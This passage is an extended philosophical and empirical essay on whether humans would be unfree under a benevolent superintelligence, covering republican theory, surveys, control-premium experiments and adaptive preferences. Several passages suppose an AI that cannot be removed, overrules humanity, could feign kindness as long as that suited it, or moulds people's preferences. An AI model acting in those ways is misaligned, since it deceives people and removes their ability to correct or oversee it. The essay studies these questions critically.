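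Luck uses air travel to show why it matters whether the best possible outcome is bad. People board planes, although a crash would kill them, because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone walking off after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds. Likewise, if becoming pets is the best outcome superintelligence can bring, and that outcome is bad, people can reject superintelligence without calculating the chance of anything worse.

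But avoiding superintelligence has to be possible. If some company or government is going to build one anyway, it matters a great deal whether it is friendly, even if Sparrow is right that it would be a master in either case. Lovett and Pettit accept that slaves had good reason to prefer a kind master. Work on friendliness is a distraction only if it takes effort away from preventing superintelligence, or makes people more willing to build it. Sparrow's conclusion is also broader than his argument supports. A hospital can stop using a program that reads X-rays, so the program dominates nobody, and the argument gives no reason to abandon research on it.

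Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination partly because of who pays for their work. Several of the organisations involved have received money from technology entrepreneurs such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and he thinks people funded this way have little reason to ask whether great wealth and power are compatible with other people's freedom. The funding might explain why these writers favour negative liberty, but it does not show that they are wrong about it.

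### Whether the same argument would make God unwelcome

Luck tests the argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's fairly minimal idea of God as a being that can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and nothing irrational would stop it from acting that way. The test requires only that God could intervene, not that God performs miracles.

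He chose God because philosophers have spent well over a thousand years thinking about a being far more powerful than humans. After describing an ideal republic in his own book, Pettit admits that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could keep it going. He may not have meant this seriously, but he apparently did not think such creatures would obviously be tyrants.

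Each of Sparrow's points also applies to God. Even a good God would be a dictator, though a benevolent one. God might listen to people before acting, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed, or look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, people should want God not to exist. Luck expects this conclusion to trouble anyone who wants a good God to exist, even if they don't believe in one, and he argues that they must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

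Some atheists will not be troubled, because they are already glad, for roughly this reason, that no such being exists. Luck's comparison also tends to hide two differences between God and a machine. God is good by definition, whereas a machine's developers might fail to make it friendly. People can also choose whether to build a superintelligence, but they have no choice about whether God exists. So someone might be happy to discover a benevolent God and still think it reckless to try to build a benevolent superintelligence.

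### Luck's two futures

Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to transform itself. In both, people grow decadent despite the machine's efforts and become afraid of losing their luxuries. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, so humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops humanity from doing this.

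Luck thinks the second is plainly better, even though the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as possible while someone can still stop us when stopping us is right. He does not think every wrong would justify interference. A machine should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly.

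A republican might answer that democracies already stop people from harming others, and do so without a master, because citizens control the police and the courts. That works when only a few citizens do harm, but in Luck's future almost everyone does, and a humanity that controlled the machine would order it not to intervene. Any check on humanity as a whole would have to be outside humanity's control. The aliens could provide one if they shared control of the machine, but humans are unlikely to let them. So Luck does describe a case in which domination seems better than freedom.

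In this case, though, the machine overrules people to protect others, not for their own good, and nothing in the story suggests that it should choose their jobs or medical treatment. The case also works only because Luck tells his readers that the machine is right. People living in that future would see an all-powerful machine blocking a plan they considered necessary for their survival, whether the machine was right or had made a terrible mistake.

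### Parents and children

Luck also appeals to an ordinary kind of domination, drawing on Anca Gheaus's work on parents and children. Gheaus argues that parents inevitably have power over their children that they could use, without punishment, in ways that do the children no good. A society could remove this power only by supervising families so closely that children would lose things they need more, such as intimacy and adequate care. She wants the "least dominating child-rearing arrangement" that still gives children what they need.

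Luck concludes that children should be as free as they can be while their parents still dominate them, and he wants something similar for humans under a superintelligence. He knows that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he uses the example of parents only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable.

Gheaus's standard is harder for a superintelligence to meet than Luck suggests. Parents can keep some unchecked power because nobody has found another way to give children a close family life. People might want a superintelligence to provide new medicines, plentiful energy and protection from disasters. To justify giving it power that nobody could take back, someone would have to show that people could not get these things from systems they could still switch off. Protection from other superintelligences may require such power, but it is hard to see why new medicines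 would.

Luck thinks building a superintelligence may be very bad, and he does not argue for doing it. He argues that if the machine were the right kind of agent, losing some freedom would not be what made building it bad. He says he is not particularly confident that it would be that kind of agent.

### Whether a small enough chance of interference matters

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would leave people less free. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would dispute that. They defend a strict version of negative liberty, on which a person's freedom depends on the range of movements that nobody physically prevents (Garnett 2022, *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*). Carter (2008) explains in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that they disagree with republicans about what freedom means, not about which policies republicans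 recommend.

Carter and Kramer can deny that a slave with a kind master is as free as anyone else, for two reasons. First, they count the combinations of actions open to a person. A slave may be able to speak frankly or to avoid a beating, but perhaps not both, while someone without a master can do both. Second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, they hold that how free people are now depends partly on how likely others are to stop them if they try something later. Masters are more likely than strangers to interfere, so people with masters are usually less free. On this view, domination is bad for freedom because of its likely effects. If a master were certain never to interfere, and the slave did not have to flatter him to keep it that way, the master's power would not reduce the slave's freedom.

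Lovett and Pettit do not ignore probability, but they use it differently. The chance that someone interferes with you is the chance that they want to, multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they want to:

P(interference) = P(wants to) × P(succeeds if it wants to)

Carter and Kramer care about the overall probability of interference, which is the chance that someone wants to interfere multiplied by the chance that they would succeed. Lovett and Pettit want protection that keeps the chance of success low, however likely anyone is to want to interfere. A burglar in a well-policed town may be very keen to break in but unlikely to get away with it. A friendly superintelligence would almost never want to interfere, but it would almost certainly succeed if it did.

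It would be odd to ignore good evidence about what a powerful party wants. If two superintelligences were equally unstoppable and one was much kinder, people would have good reason to prefer the kinder one, and Carter and Kramer can say that people would be freer under it. But the argument from probability is only as reliable as the probability estimate it uses. Nobody has a long record of how superintelligences behave, and a clever enough machine could appear kind for as long as that suited it.

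Kramer's example is a gentle giant who has overwhelming power over his neighbours but lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Simpson reports Kramer's view that the giant dominates the neighbours without making them any less free. If this is right, people could still be free with a friendly superintelligence as their master, contrary to Sparrow's assumption that having a master makes people unfree. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, takes a middle position, arguing that domination lowers the value of people's freedom without reducing how much they have. On this view, the giant's neighbours might have plenty of freedom, but it would be worth less to them than if he were not there.

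Republicans have also struggled to say how much protection is enough. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody could walk down a street freely, since someone might stab them. Pettit therefore requires that nobody can interfere with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether a stabber acts with impunity if courts prosecute 70% of stabbings, and points out that some people would still get stabbed if courts prosecuted all of them.

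Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have proposed an answer, which the encyclopedia explains by comparing husbands in two societies. In a society that allows men to bully their wives, news that a particular husband never would makes a practical difference, since an employer, for example, might then offer his wife a job. In San Francisco the same news would change nothing, because people already expect husbands to behave decently. Ingham and Lovett say the possibility that a husband will become a bully matters in the first society, where his wife is unfree, but people can ignore it in San Francisco.

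The proposal has the strange result that people could come to count as free while a superintelligence kept all its power over them. Just after the machine arrived, proof that it was kind would be the most important news in the world, so people would count as unfree. If it then behaved well for a hundred years and everyone stopped thinking about it, the same proof would change nothing, so people would count as free. Critics have similarly argued that a husband who could lock his wife in the house would still dominate her even if everyone knew that she was too ill to want to leave.

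### Whether ordinary neighbours are masters too

Simpson argues that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could do so alone. If one is ready to attack and the other two refuse out of kindness, the slave depends on the kindness of both. Simpson then supposes that all three are kind. The slave is safer, but he still has reason to stay in their favor and only their good will restrains them, so he is still unfree by Pettit's standard.

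Everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. Simpson gives the real-life example of a Dalit man, a member of the group India's caste system treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely come to reject caste. The man now fills his bucket without a thought, but only the villagers' convictions prevent an attack, and Pettit does not accept convictions as protection.

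Pettit cannot simply say that loose groups do not count, because he relies on one himself. He thinks citizens avoid domination by the state only if they could rise up against it together. Simpson argues that people able to bring down a government must also be able to crush any individual, so either the state dominates everyone or the people do.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has no power to act until its members can coordinate. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could attack her successfully. Two people who wanted to attack her would each have to know that the other did, and they would need an obvious plan, such as where to meet. In a decent society it is risky to ask a neighbour to join in a mugging, so they would probably never find out about each other. Lovett and Pettit call such a pair a "potential team" and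 say that only a "capable team" can dominate anyone. The white customers in a café in the American South in the early 20th century were a capable team. They all knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody said a word.

Citizens can act together effectively against a government that breaks the constitution, because they have campaign groups, shared rules and memories of earlier protests. The same rules make it hard to organise a mob against someone chosen at random. This answers the case of the strangers in the park well, but it works less well for the three masters, who could organise themselves very easily. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have reason to fear the masters, but say they do not dominate him until they have the ability to act together. A theory that began with slaves who live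 in fear of their masters should not lead to that conclusion.

Simpson has since argued that large or well-placed groups would still count as capable teams. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) thinks republican freedom might be possible but finds its protection requirement too vague to be sure.

Whichever side is right about neighbours, the reply isn't reassuring about a superintelligence, which would not need an accomplice. The reply also raises the question of whether humans could be a capable team against the machine, which would be difficult if it could read their messages. Lovett and Pettit worry that citizens may lose the ability to resist a government if it has bought them off with "bread and circuses". A friendly superintelligence could have the same effect without meaning to, by making everyone comfortable.

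Simpson concludes that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's decency. If your neighbours' good character can leave you free, perhaps a kind superintelligence's could too. But a village turns against someone only if many people abandon their principles at about the same time, and those who don't can warn the victim or call the police, whereas a single superintelligence would only have to change its mind once.

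### Two rulers

The theories differ most clearly when applied to two imaginary rulers. One interferes in 30% of people's choices but can be removed whenever they like, while the other interferes in only 0.1% but can never be removed. For someone who makes 1,000 choices a year, the removable ruler would interfere 300 times and the permanent one once. None of these philosophers discusses this pair, so the rankings below are inferences from their theories.

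| Theory | Better ruler | What could change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit and Sparrow | The removable one | If people could remove it only on paper |
| Carter and Kramer | The permanent one | If it might start to interfere much more |
| Simpson | The permanent one, if its good character is reliable | If its restraint was only a matter of convenience |
| Boccacci | The permanent one for the amount of freedom, the removable one for avoiding domination | How much domination lowers the value of freedom |
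| Luck | It depends on why each ruler interferes | If the permanent ruler stopped people for bad reasons |

Pettit's ranking is less secure than it looks. A majority that likes the removable ruler can keep it in office while all the interference falls on a minority, who might reasonably envy the subjects of the permanent ruler. Pettit would say that the minority lacks an equal share of control. That is a fair answer, but it means that a ruler is harmless only if people share the power to remove it on roughly equal terms.

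Carter and Kramer's ranking depends on how long the permanent ruler stays as it is. Suppose that at the start of each year it has a 1% chance of becoming a tyrant that interferes in every choice, and that it never changes back. If every choice counts equally, people could expect it to interfere in about 32% of their choices over an eighty-year life. If the removable ruler had the same 1% chance each year, and people needed a year to replace it with another like the original, the share of choices they could expect it to interfere in would rise only from 30% to about 31%.

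So if both rulers had the same small risk of becoming tyrants, even someone who cared only about the amount of interference would narrowly prefer the ruler that people could remove. At half the risk, that person would again prefer the permanent ruler over one lifetime. The difference grows over several generations. At a risk of 1% a year, the permanent ruler would have a 95% chance of becoming a tyrant within 300 years.

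## What surveys and experiments show about giving up control

Wozniak's claim that people "want to be the family pet" can be tested, but hardly anyone has tested it directly. The closest attempt is a poll about a set of imagined futures. In more recent surveys about superintelligence, people are seldom asked whether they would accept a kind one as their ruler. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which people paid to keep control of a decision or chose between real and simulated lives, and from records of how people use AI today.

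### Tegmark's scenarios

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. Six of the futures concern who controls whom.

| Scenario | Who is in charge | How people feel about it |
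|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | The AI, openly, through strict rules | Most think it is a good thing |
| Protector god | The AI, in hiding | They feel in control of their destiny, and many doubt that the AI exists |
| Zookeeper | The AI, openly | They feel like zoo animals and lament their fate |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | Not stated |
| Egalitarian utopia | No single party. People have abolished property and have a guaranteed income | Not stated, but they live in peace |
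| Libertarian utopia | No single party. Property rights keep the peace between people and superintelligences | Not stated, but they live in peace |

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, people live attractive lives under an AI that has ended disease, poverty and crime. The AI divides the Earth into sectors with different rules, so a religious person can live among fellow believers while someone else spends the weekend in a sector devoted to pleasure. It forbids people everywhere to make weapons, evade its surveillance or build a rival superintelligence. Some people are still dissatisfied. They want more children than the AI allows or find their lives hollow, and they have no say in humanity's future.

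The zookeeper has as much power as the benevolent dictator, but in summarizing the scenarios, Conn describes the people under the zookeeper as miserable. Anyone who prefers the dictator may simply prefer happiness to misery. To find out what people think about control, a pollster would have to describe two equally happy groups, only one of which had a master.

The protector god comes closer to such a test, because it intervenes so discreetly that people feel free. Sparrow would say that it dominates them anyway. But people might choose this scenario for the happiness, the limited interference or the feeling of control, and we couldn't tell which from their choice alone.

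In the enslaved god scenario, only some humans would control the AI. According to Conn's summary, the technology could do good or harm depending on who those people are. Everyone else might have a human master instead of a machine one.

Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people to take an online survey that accompanied his book. He asked them whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the book's twelve futures they preferred. Few pollsters have asked these questions since.

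The survey is weak evidence of what the public wants, whichever scenario came first, because its respondents chose to take part. Anyone could take it, and those who did had presumably heard of the book or the institute and cared enough about the subject to answer. Having more respondents of this kind would not make the sample more representative. With twelve options, supporters of rule by AI could also split their votes between the dictator, the protector god and others, so a different future could win even if most people were willing to have an AI in charge.

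Other open polls have the same weakness. Adrien's *Will AI surpass us?* reports a September 2025 poll by the website Live Science, whose respondents had read an article about AI overtaking humans and then decided to vote. Nearly half wanted to stop AI development immediately, and another 30% wanted to slow it down until there were adequate safeguards. Only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

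### What the public says about superintelligence

The best recent evidence on attitudes to superintelligence itself comes from a national survey of 2,000 American adults, which the Future of Life Institute conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute first gave respondents a brief description of the main terms. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

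The phrase "safe and controllable" combines two conditions. Someone happy to live under a benevolent dictator might want proof that the AI was safe but not need humans to control it, while someone who agreed with Sparrow would insist on control even if the AI was perfectly safe. Both could give the same answer, so the 64% could include people who would accept a kind master as well as people who would not.

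The survey also asked people to rate reasons for and against developing advanced AI. The most popular reasons in favour were solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance. The strongest reasons against were human extinction, enfeeblement (people becoming weak and dependent) and the concentration of power. But because people rated each reason separately, the results don't show how much enfeeblement they would accept in exchange for abundance, which Wozniak's claim depends on.

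The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, released these results alongside a public call for one. In its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted maximum speed from 100%. If 64% wanted to wait for proof or never build superintelligence, about 31% were in neither group. Tegmark counts them all as opponents of a race, but they might be undecided, or happy with fairly fast development under light rules.

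An older poll with different wording produced a similar figure. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% of 1,118 American voters agreed that regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for stricter regulation. The similar results are some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one choice of words, though they would be more convincing if one of the sponsors had wanted the opposite answer.

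*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Researchers showed people pairs of imaginary policies that differed in several ways at once, and used their choices to work out how much each feature mattered. People generally put safety ahead of innovation, preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, and preferred international rules to national ones. The strength of these preferences varied between countries and between uses of AI.

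This design avoids some of the problems of a single loaded question, but every policy in it leaves humans in charge. So do the answers the Future of Life Institute received about who should decide the direction of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies a close second. These answers don't show whether people who would rather trust a scientific body than a technology company with AI would trust AI itself more than either, as a voter who thinks all politicians are corrupt might.

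Surveys about what people expect are even less useful for this purpose. Researchers in Sweden asked, in a questionnaire included in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), whether AI development will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". People who expect superintelligence but think humans will control it have to answer no, as do people who think superintelligence is impossible. Those who answer yes may dread such machines or look forward to them.

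Survey respondents may also understand the terms differently from the researchers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 expected the first AGI in two years but the first human-level AI in five. The two terms mean much the same, so many respondents must have been reacting to unfamiliar words. Respondents also expected superintelligence in five years, the same as for human-level AI. If people are unsure what superintelligence means, their answers about whether to welcome it are hard to interpret.

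### What people pay to keep a decision

Answers to surveys cost nothing. Economists have tried to measure how much people value control by making them pay for it.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014) reports an experiment that Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz ran in a Zurich laboratory. Each participant acting as principal could make a decision about a risky project herself or leave it to another participant, the agent. The decision affected what both of them earned. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before handing the decision over. At that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

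Later, the researchers presented the two options to each participant again as plain lotteries with the same chances and payments, but with no decision to keep or give away. If she had cared only about money, the two lotteries should have been worth the same to her. On average, participants valued the lottery that came from delegating 16.7% more than the one that came from keeping control. At that average, someone who could keep the decision and have a gamble worth 100 francs to her would have refused to delegate until the agent offered a gamble worth about 117. A large majority of participants valued control for its own sake to some extent.

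David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler used a simpler design in *The Control Premium* (2014). Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. The researchers separately asked them how likely they and their partner were to answer correctly, to distinguish overconfidence from a desire for control. If participants had cared only about making money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, based on their own estimates. They did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to rely on themselves.

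Both experiments show that people dislike handing over a decision even when doing so would earn them more, but that they will give up only a fairly small share of their earnings to avoid it. Taken literally, this means that someone who will give up 15% of her earnings to keep control should hand it over to anyone who can raise those earnings by more than about 18%. A superintelligence that could cure her diseases and double her income would offer far more than that.

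That calculation is unreliable because the participants gave up only one decision about a small sum, in a session lasting an hour or two, and kept control of all their other decisions. If a woman lets a friend choose the restaurant in return for a small discount, that doesn't tell us how much someone would have to pay her to let the friend choose her husband. People may also value control much more when they have less of it left, and researchers could not ethically test this by taking away all the control a person has.

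There is also some doubt about what the participants were paying for, because in the Zurich experiment the person who kept the decision also had power over the other person's earnings. In *Freedom, Power and Interference*, Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel tried to separate three possible motives: wanting to determine one's own outcome, wanting to influence someone else's, and wanting one's outcome not to depend on someone else's preferences. The last motive explained most of the value people put on decision rights.

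That result is closer to Pettit's concern about living at another's discretion than to a simple love of choosing. But the other party in these experiments was human. People who resent depending on another person's wishes might mind depending on an AI less if they saw it as something like the weather, with no wishes of its own, or more if they saw it as an intruder.

### Real lives and simulated ones

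The philosopher Robert Nozick described a more extreme choice between comfort and control in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Someone in the tank could believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to be a certain kind of person and to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

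Most people refuse to enter the experience machine when researchers pose the question as Nozick did. Dan Weijers found in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014) that 84% preferred real life. But Felipe De Brigard had already shown in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) that the answer changes if people imagine they are already inside the machine.

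De Brigard asked American undergraduates to imagine a stranger telling them that, by mistake, their whole life so far had been a simulation, and that they could now stay in it or leave. He gave separate groups different information about their real life outside. The share who chose to stay was 46% when he told them nothing about that life, 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

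De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they already have. Caring above all about living in the real world should have led nearly everyone to leave for Monaco, and caring only about pleasant experiences would not easily explain why so many people refuse to plug in when they start outside. This preference may not always be a bias. A student who stays in the simulation keeps the only parents and friends she has ever known, and she might think that is a good enough reason to turn down a fortune.

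Weijers tried to remove the influence of people's attachment to their current lives. He asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his time in an experience machine and half in reality, and who now had to choose one for good. Respondents were split fairly evenly. The large majority for reality in Nozick's version had depended heavily on who was choosing and where they started.

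People's willingness to accept comfort also depends on how it is provided. In *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that only about three in ten people would plug into the machine, but just over half would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. The tank and electrodes alone evidently put some people off, and people were much more willing to accept help that let them go on living their own lives.

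None of these studies is about living under a master. People in Nozick's experience machine lose contact with reality, while a superintelligence's pets could have real friends, gardens and dogs. Someone might refuse the machine because its pleasures are fake, yet accept a benevolent dictator who offers real ones. Someone else might accept the machine but refuse the dictator, because the machine's users choose their experiences in advance and so have more say than most pets.

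But the importance of the starting point probably carries over. People surveyed in 2026 already live in a world that humans run, so accepting rule by a superintelligence would mean giving something up. People born a century after such a machine took charge would be in the position of De Brigard's students. If offered the chance to remove it, many might prefer the only life they knew. Their answer would not show that Wozniak was right about people in 2015, and people refusing such rule today would not predict what those later generations would choose. Whether such a preference should count is a separate question.

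A conjoint experiment could test some of this. Researchers could describe societies that differ in how comfortable people are, whether a human or an AI rules, and whether people can remove the ruler. They could then tell half the respondents that they already live in one of these societies. Unlike Tegmark's scenarios, this design would at least separate comfort from control, but respondents would still be guessing about a life they had never led.

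The pill also suggests that the word "pet" may affect people's answers. Hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in someone's house. Many more might accept a company's offer of an assistant that handled their money, health and calendar better than they could, and after accepting enough such offers, they could end up in much the same position as a pet.

### How readily people delegate to AI

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. He predicts that people would gradually ask it what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, because deciding for themselves would produce worse results. They would also lose the skill of deciding through lack of practice, making it even harder to make the next decision themselves. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship,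 a form of guardianship for adults. People would then have to choose between living worse lives of their own and submitting "as something of a slave".

Krook's claim that people are "all too eager" to trade liberty for convenience needs evidence, and records of how people use AI provide some. The *Anthropic Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which people gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a whole task to complete with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Part of the rise could reflect better models, since it makes sense to delegate more to a system that makes fewer mistakes. Much of the work was also writing and programming, which people were glad to leave to others long before AI.

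Personal decisions are closer to what Krook has in mind. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might be distorting people's beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. In some of them, people asked Claude to write an emotional message to a partner or relative and apparently sent it word for word. A few addressed the model as "Master", though some may have been role-playing.

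People rated these conversations higher than ordinary ones, so many of them liked having the AI take over, at least at the time. But ratings tended to be lower than usual when there were signs that people had acted on the AI's judgements or sent messages it had written. Some wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition. This is a small piece of evidence that people may enjoy giving up a decision and later wish they had kept it. It comes from one company's users, and the researchers used an AI model to classify the conversations.

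Asked in general terms, people say they want more control over AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, found that nearly three-quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities, but about six in ten wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. About two-thirds thought AI should play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love, and even more rejected any role for it in advising people about their faith. Krook expects people to let AI choose their partners, but most Americans currently reject the idea. Their behaviour might not match their answers, since people told pollsters for years that they valued their privacy while routinely accepting cookies online.

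Delegation can also be attractive because it lets people profit from cheating without having to tell a lie or explicitly order one. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as maximising profit, and leave the reporting to it. Yet about three-quarters said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves in future, which suggests that people who would like to keep their decisions may still give away the ones they would be ashamed to make.

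People seem much more willing to hand over a decision if they can take it back. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were considerably more likely to rely on an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Programmers behave similarly with AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But as experienced users moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

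These programmers gave the agent more freedom but kept the power to stop it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether people would accept a superintelligence that nobody could stop. In terms of the two imaginary rulers, they chose one they could remove at any moment. But that power is less useful if they can no longer do the work themselves, because a programmer who has forgotten how to write the code can interrupt the agent but then has to ask it to continue.

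## Whether choosing to be looked after would settle the matter

Suppose that, whatever people tell pollsters today, most of them decided to let a kind superintelligence run the world. They might expect it to cure their diseases, end poverty and make fewer mistakes than any government. One could argue that their decision would make the arrangement acceptable, because people know better than anyone else what is good for them, they would be choosing freely, and their choice would wrong nobody else. If all three claims are true, it is hard to see who could object.

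Much of this reasoning comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people answer to society only for actions that affect others, and that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they chose is "desirable, or at the least endurable" to them. In his example, if a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. By that standard, Sparrow may warn people about a superintelligent master but may not stop them from having one.

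### The fox and the grapes

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster doubted that what people want is always a good guide to how others should treat them. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when someone forms it by adjusting to restricted options. He uses the concept to criticize the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his preference doesn't excuse whoever keeps them from him.

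Adjusting one's wants to what is available is not always a mistake. The *Preface* to the 2016 edition contrasts the fox with Stoics and Buddhists, who may deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, which seems rational. The fox has no such plan, and a process he is unaware of changes his mind. Elster also argues that if people's preferences could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so no one could use their satisfaction to choose between policies.

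People who think superintelligence is inevitable are in roughly the fox's position. Wozniak's change of mind in 2015 might be an example, although he gave reasons for it, and a few press reports aren't enough to judge his motives fairly. But anyone who had concluded that nothing could be done would have a strong motive to find such reasons.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about poor women in the global South, rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are unconscious and irrational. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her definition. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining it critically and experiencing better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps her idea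 of flourishing vague so that people from different cultures can agree on it.

She also warns outsiders against assuming too readily that people's preferences are adaptive. A woman who has unprotected sex with a husband who may have HIV may not want to, but may have decided that angering him and losing the income and safety he provides would be worse. Outsiders can also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

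The evidence supports both the theory and the warning, according to Ingrid Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed in full-time education at sixteen, even when they had the opportunity. David Clark reviewed research on poorer countries and found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to hardship.

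### The contented slave

Slaveholders often claimed that their slaves were happy. Krook quotes George Fitzhugh, who wrote in 1857 that the slaves of the American South were the happiest people in the world, and James Henry Hammond, who told the Senate a year later that they were "happy, content, unaspiring". Hammond meant "unaspiring" as reassurance, but Elster would expect people to be unaspiring when they had nothing to aspire to. The claim that slaves were happy was also unreliable. Northern visitors took slaves' singing in the fields for contentment, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves "sing most when they are most unhappy".

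Krook concludes that nobody can be truly happy without freedom. He can't show this, and it is a risky basis for opposing slavery, because a single happy slave would refute it. It is safer to admit that some slaves may have been content and ask whether that justified keeping them enslaved. Elster would say that a master could not defend keeping a slave by citing the slave's contentment if the slave had stopped wanting freedom because he could not get it. Khader would probably agree, since a man whose master can whip him or sell his children lacks some of the most basic conditions for flourishing.

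Elster and Khader would disagree more about people living under a kind superintelligence. Elster would call their contentment adaptive if they stopped wanting control because it was out of reach, however pleasant their lives were. Khader's definition requires that they lack something basic. Healthy, educated people with friends and plenty of free time would meet most standards of minimal flourishing, so their contentment would count as adaptive for her only if basic flourishing includes having a say in how one is ruled. Sparrow and his opponents disagree about whether it does.

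Donald Bruckner takes a more favourable view in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), arguing that many of these preferences are fully rational and that the test is the person's own appraisal of them. A pianist who injures her hand, takes up teaching and comes to love it may know how her new preference arose and be glad of it. Someone who understood why she had come to like living under a superintelligence, and still approved, would seem to pass the same test, though the test works only if the appraisal is her own.

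### When the ruler can shape the answer

A superintelligence could influence both what people prefer and how they judge those preferences. Krook mentions Hinton's comparison with an adult who can talk a three-year-old into almost anything. The machine would not have to lie. It might teach the children, recommend the books and introduce the couples, and each generation might turn out a little more satisfied than the last. Mill opposed letting the state run all the schools for a similar reason. He called state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", in whatever mould pleased those in power.

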